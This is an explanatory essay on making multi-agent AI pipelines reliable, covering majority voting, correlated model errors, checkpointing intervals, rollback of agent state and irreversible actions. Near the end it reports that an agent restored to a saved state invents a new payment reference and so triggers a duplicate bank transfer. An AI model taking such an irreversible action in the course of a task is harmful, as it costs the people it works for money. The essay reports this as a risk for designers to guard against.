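### What a majority vote gains

If each agent is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

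chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3 × p² × (1 − p)

If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.729 for all three being right plus 0.243 for exactly two). By the product rule, voting at every step raises the success rate of a 20-step chain from 12% to 57%.

| Agents per step | Step right | All 20 steps right | Attempts used |
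|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12% | 20 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 57% | 60 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 84% | 100 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 95% | 140 |

Alternatively, three teams could each do all 20 steps and vote once at the end. That also takes 60 attempts, but the majority would be right only 4% of the time, because each team has a 12% chance of success and at least two have to succeed. A vote at each step removes an error before the next agent builds on it.

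Majority voting lowers accuracy when agents are wrong more often than right. If each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

John von Neumann founded this line of work with *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), based on his 1952 lectures. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analysed computers built from three identical modules and a voting circuit, including cases where the voting circuit itself fails. Vote counting can also fail among agents. Ordinary software can count votes exactly when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but another model may have to decide which free-text answers match. If that model is right 99% of the time, the 57% in the table drops to 46%.

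### A million steps without an error

The most impressive use of voting is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Agents solved a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, the success rate of single models dropped to zero soon after the puzzle passed six disks, which take 63 moves.

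Meyerson and colleagues had each agent make a single move. The agent received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and replied with the next move and the resulting position. Several agents voted on each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system discarded any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because both tend to accompany confused reasoning. Replies over about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time, compared with roughly 99.9% for shorter ones. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even then, and got every move right.

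If the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer (the worst case), then:

chance that the right answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

When agents are right 90% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes gives the right answer 99.9% of the time and takes 3.7 votes on average. This is more reliable than a fixed panel of five, and it uses fewer votes on average because most steps end after three.

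The required lead grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a lead of three leaves about one error in 970,000 steps, so the million-step puzzle would succeed about a third of the time. A lead of four leaves about one error in 96 million steps and raises the success rate to 99%. Each extra vote of lead therefore allows a job about 99 times as long. For a job of s steps, the total number of votes grows as s × ln s, but the running time grows only in proportion to s because votes on the same step can run in parallel.

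Giving each agent more moves soon makes the method impractical. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, 100 moves per agent would roughly double the cost and 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000, assuming 99% accuracy per move and a 95% target for solving the whole puzzle. An agent would get all 1,000 moves right about once in 23,000 attempts, so two matching correct answers would hardly ever turn up.

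One move took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies that the paper prints, the agents had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end. Accepting long or badly formatted replies would have made such repeated mistakes more common, so the main benefit of discarding those replies was that the votes became more independent.

### Why a puzzle suits the method

Under the given strategy, each step has exactly one correct move, so software can count matching votes. The next agent needs to know only the position of the disks, and the moves are about equally hard. Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents the strategy and left for future work tasks in which agents must find one. A short ordinary program could solve the puzzle, but they chose it to measure reliability over many steps.

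Nobody seems to have published a comparable result on open-ended work. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues let agents decide how to split up multiplication problems and vote on each split. The system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers, but each problem has only one right answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds that the million-step result fits its mathematical theory of reliable networks. The theory doesn't cover debates, in which agents can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

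Voting on programs has worked less well. If five agents write the server code for the six-task release, all five programs may be correct without any two matching. *DIANOIA* (2026) gives this as the main reason that voting over five attempts added only 2 percentage points on a programming test and half a point on a test of tool calls. Its own method runs the programs and uses the results to choose between them.

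### Programs that fail together

N-version programming is an older form of voting in which several programmers independently write the same program and a voter compares the programs' outputs rather than their code. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and describes new interest in it now that AI has made extra versions much cheaper to write.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases.

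Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

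Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may still help, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The programs were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other versions.

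### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

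A panel of similar models is therefore worth much less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the panel is worth about as much as this many independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × ρ)

With a measured correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The right answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so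 some of these errors may be differences of interpretation.

Weak voters can also outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a system that picks one of the models' answers can't be right when every model is wrong. All 67 models in the study were wrong on 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems. The rates were 7.9% on programming tasks and 12.7% on science questions without answer options.

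Choosing models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but the gain can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ are both wrong:

both wrong = e₁ × e₂ + ρ × √(e₁ × (1 − e₁) × e₂ × (1 − e₂))

Using simple classifiers that read models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates instead would reduce them to 2.0%. But in the study, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, only slightly fewer than the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, mixing families made the result slightly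 worse.

They also suggest asking each model about a claim and its opposite, a test that needs no answer key. If two models accept both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they share an error. The test misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### The three-agent vote with shared failures

The result of the original example changes a good deal if the agents share some failures. In the table, each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, but in some cases they all fail together. Their other errors are independent.

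| Cases in which all fail together | Correlation between two agents | Majority of three right | All 20 steps right, 3 agents per step | All 20 steps right, unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 97.2% | 57% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.18 | 96.1% | 46% | 67% |
| 4% | 0.38 | 94.9% | 35% | 44% |
| 10% | 1 | 90% | 12% | 12% |

The third row has about the same correlation as Kohli's judges. Three agents per step still nearly triple the chain's success rate, from 12% to 35%, but adding more agents can't raise it above 44%, however many are added.

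Agents also share errors when they share instructions, so a vote can't correct the misread tax rule, even if the models come from different companies. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each voter. This could help when a particular wording confuses the model, but not when the specification itself is wrong.

### Retrying only what fails a check

An orchestrator with a good check can retry failed steps instead of running every step three times. If the check catches every error, raises no false alarms and each retry is independent, the 20-step chain takes about 22 attempts on average and always succeeds. If the check misses one error in five, the chain succeeds 64% of the time. Even if each check counts as an attempt, the total is about 44, compared with 60 for a three-agent vote, which succeeds 57% of the time.

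Voting is more useful when no such check exists. But if an agent makes the same mistake every time, the vote will be unanimous for the wrong answer, whereas a sound check will keep rejecting the work, so the orchestrator at least learns that something is wrong.

### Saving a state and returning to it

To retry a step, an agent needs the state of the work from before the step began. On a long job, the orchestrator can periodically save a copy of the files and the agent's context, so a crash destroys only the work done since the last save. Supercomputer programs do this routinely because the largest machines have several failures a day.

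Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a crash. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, derive the best interval. Let W be the working time between saves, C the time a save takes and M the average time between failures. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so:

share of time lost ≈ C ÷ W + W ÷ (2 × M)

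The loss is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the Young-Daly formula:

W = √(2 × C × M)

If a save takes 1 minute and failures come every 200 minutes on average, the agent should save every 20 minutes. It then loses about 5% of its time to saving and 5% to repeated work. An interval of 10 or 40 minutes would raise the total loss only from 10% to 12.5%, so a rough estimate of the failure rate is enough.

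### Why silent errors need a check before each save

The Young-Daly formula assumes that failures are noticed immediately. A silent error may go unnoticed until after the next save, which then contains the error. If the database agent stores prices in the wrong unit at minute 15, saves at minute 20 and discovers the problem at minute 30, returning to the last save restores the wrong prices.

Keeping several old saves helps only if one of them is sound and someone can tell which. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) shows that saving more often can increase the risk of losing every sound save. In its example, a ten-day job suffers an error about every nine hours, each error takes about 18 minutes to detect, and the machine keeps only the last three saves. When a save takes 10 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100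 minutes, and the risk is about 1 in 2,600. When a save takes 1 minute, the best interval by the usual formula drops below 35 minutes, and the risk rises to one half because new saves replace the last sound one sooner.

A check before each save removes this danger if it catches every error. But an error is then always discovered at the end of an interval, so the agent has to repeat the whole interval instead of half of it on average. With V for the time the check takes and M for the average time between silent errors:

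share of time lost ≈ (C + V) ÷ W + W ÷ M

W = √(M × (C + V))

If the save and the check take 1 minute each, the best interval is again 20 minutes, but the loss doubles to 20%.

For agents, copying files may take seconds and a proper check several minutes, so one option is to save several times for each check. Aupy and colleagues also considered this and found that, with 6-second saves and 100-second checks, three saves per check was best, but only slightly better than checking before every save. An orchestrator that does this should keep the last save that passed a check and every save after it.

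Checks on agents' work also miss errors, so some saved states will be wrong even though they passed. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues report that imperfect checks are still worth using, though spacing them evenly is no longer best. They also describe combining saves with voting, where three machines do the same work and save only if at least two agree. If all three differ, the machines return to the previous save.

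### What an agent should remember after going back

Restoring only the files leaves the agent with a context describing work that no longer exists. Restoring the context as well removes the record of the agent's earlier mistakes, which should help, since Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors after seeing their own. But an agent with no memory of the failed attempt may repeat it.

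*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool to return to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The agent has to give a reason for going back, such as an assumption it now believes is false. This method offers little protection against silent errors because the agent has to notice the problem first. A mistaken lesson could also mislead the next attempt.

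In a delegation chain, the orchestrator also has to decide which agents' work to roll back. If it rolls the database back to hour 5 of the release, the server agent may still be writing code for the newer version. Rolling back too many agents too far discards sound work. *ACRFence* (2026) lists cases in which Cursor's undo function reverted the changes of unrelated agents.

### Actions that no restore can undo

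A saved state covers only what the system controls. If an agent sends an email or pays an invoice, returning to an earlier state does not undo that action. The restored agent may also have no record of the action and repeat it.

Repeated payments are a particular risk with language models. Payment services often recognise a repeated request by its reference number, and an ordinary program sends the same number when it tries again. *ACRFence* describes an agent that makes up a new reference number after being restored to a saved state, so the bank accepts the second transfer as a new one. It also cites the documentation for Google's agent toolkit, which warns that returning to an earlier state can't undo effects outside the system.

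Developers can keep a log of outside actions that survives a restore, so that the agent reuses the recorded result instead of repeating the action. Some systems also record a compensating action for each one, such as a refund for a payment. Wang and colleagues, who studied errors in long-running agents, note that this works only if such an action exists and succeeds. A second email can correct the first, but the recipient may already have acted on the first one. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, very few systems can undo outside effects.

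It is safer to delay an irreversible action until it has passed a check or a vote. In the release, the server code could put its first bills in an outbox. The orchestrator would then send them only after an agent had compared one of them with the customer's original request.
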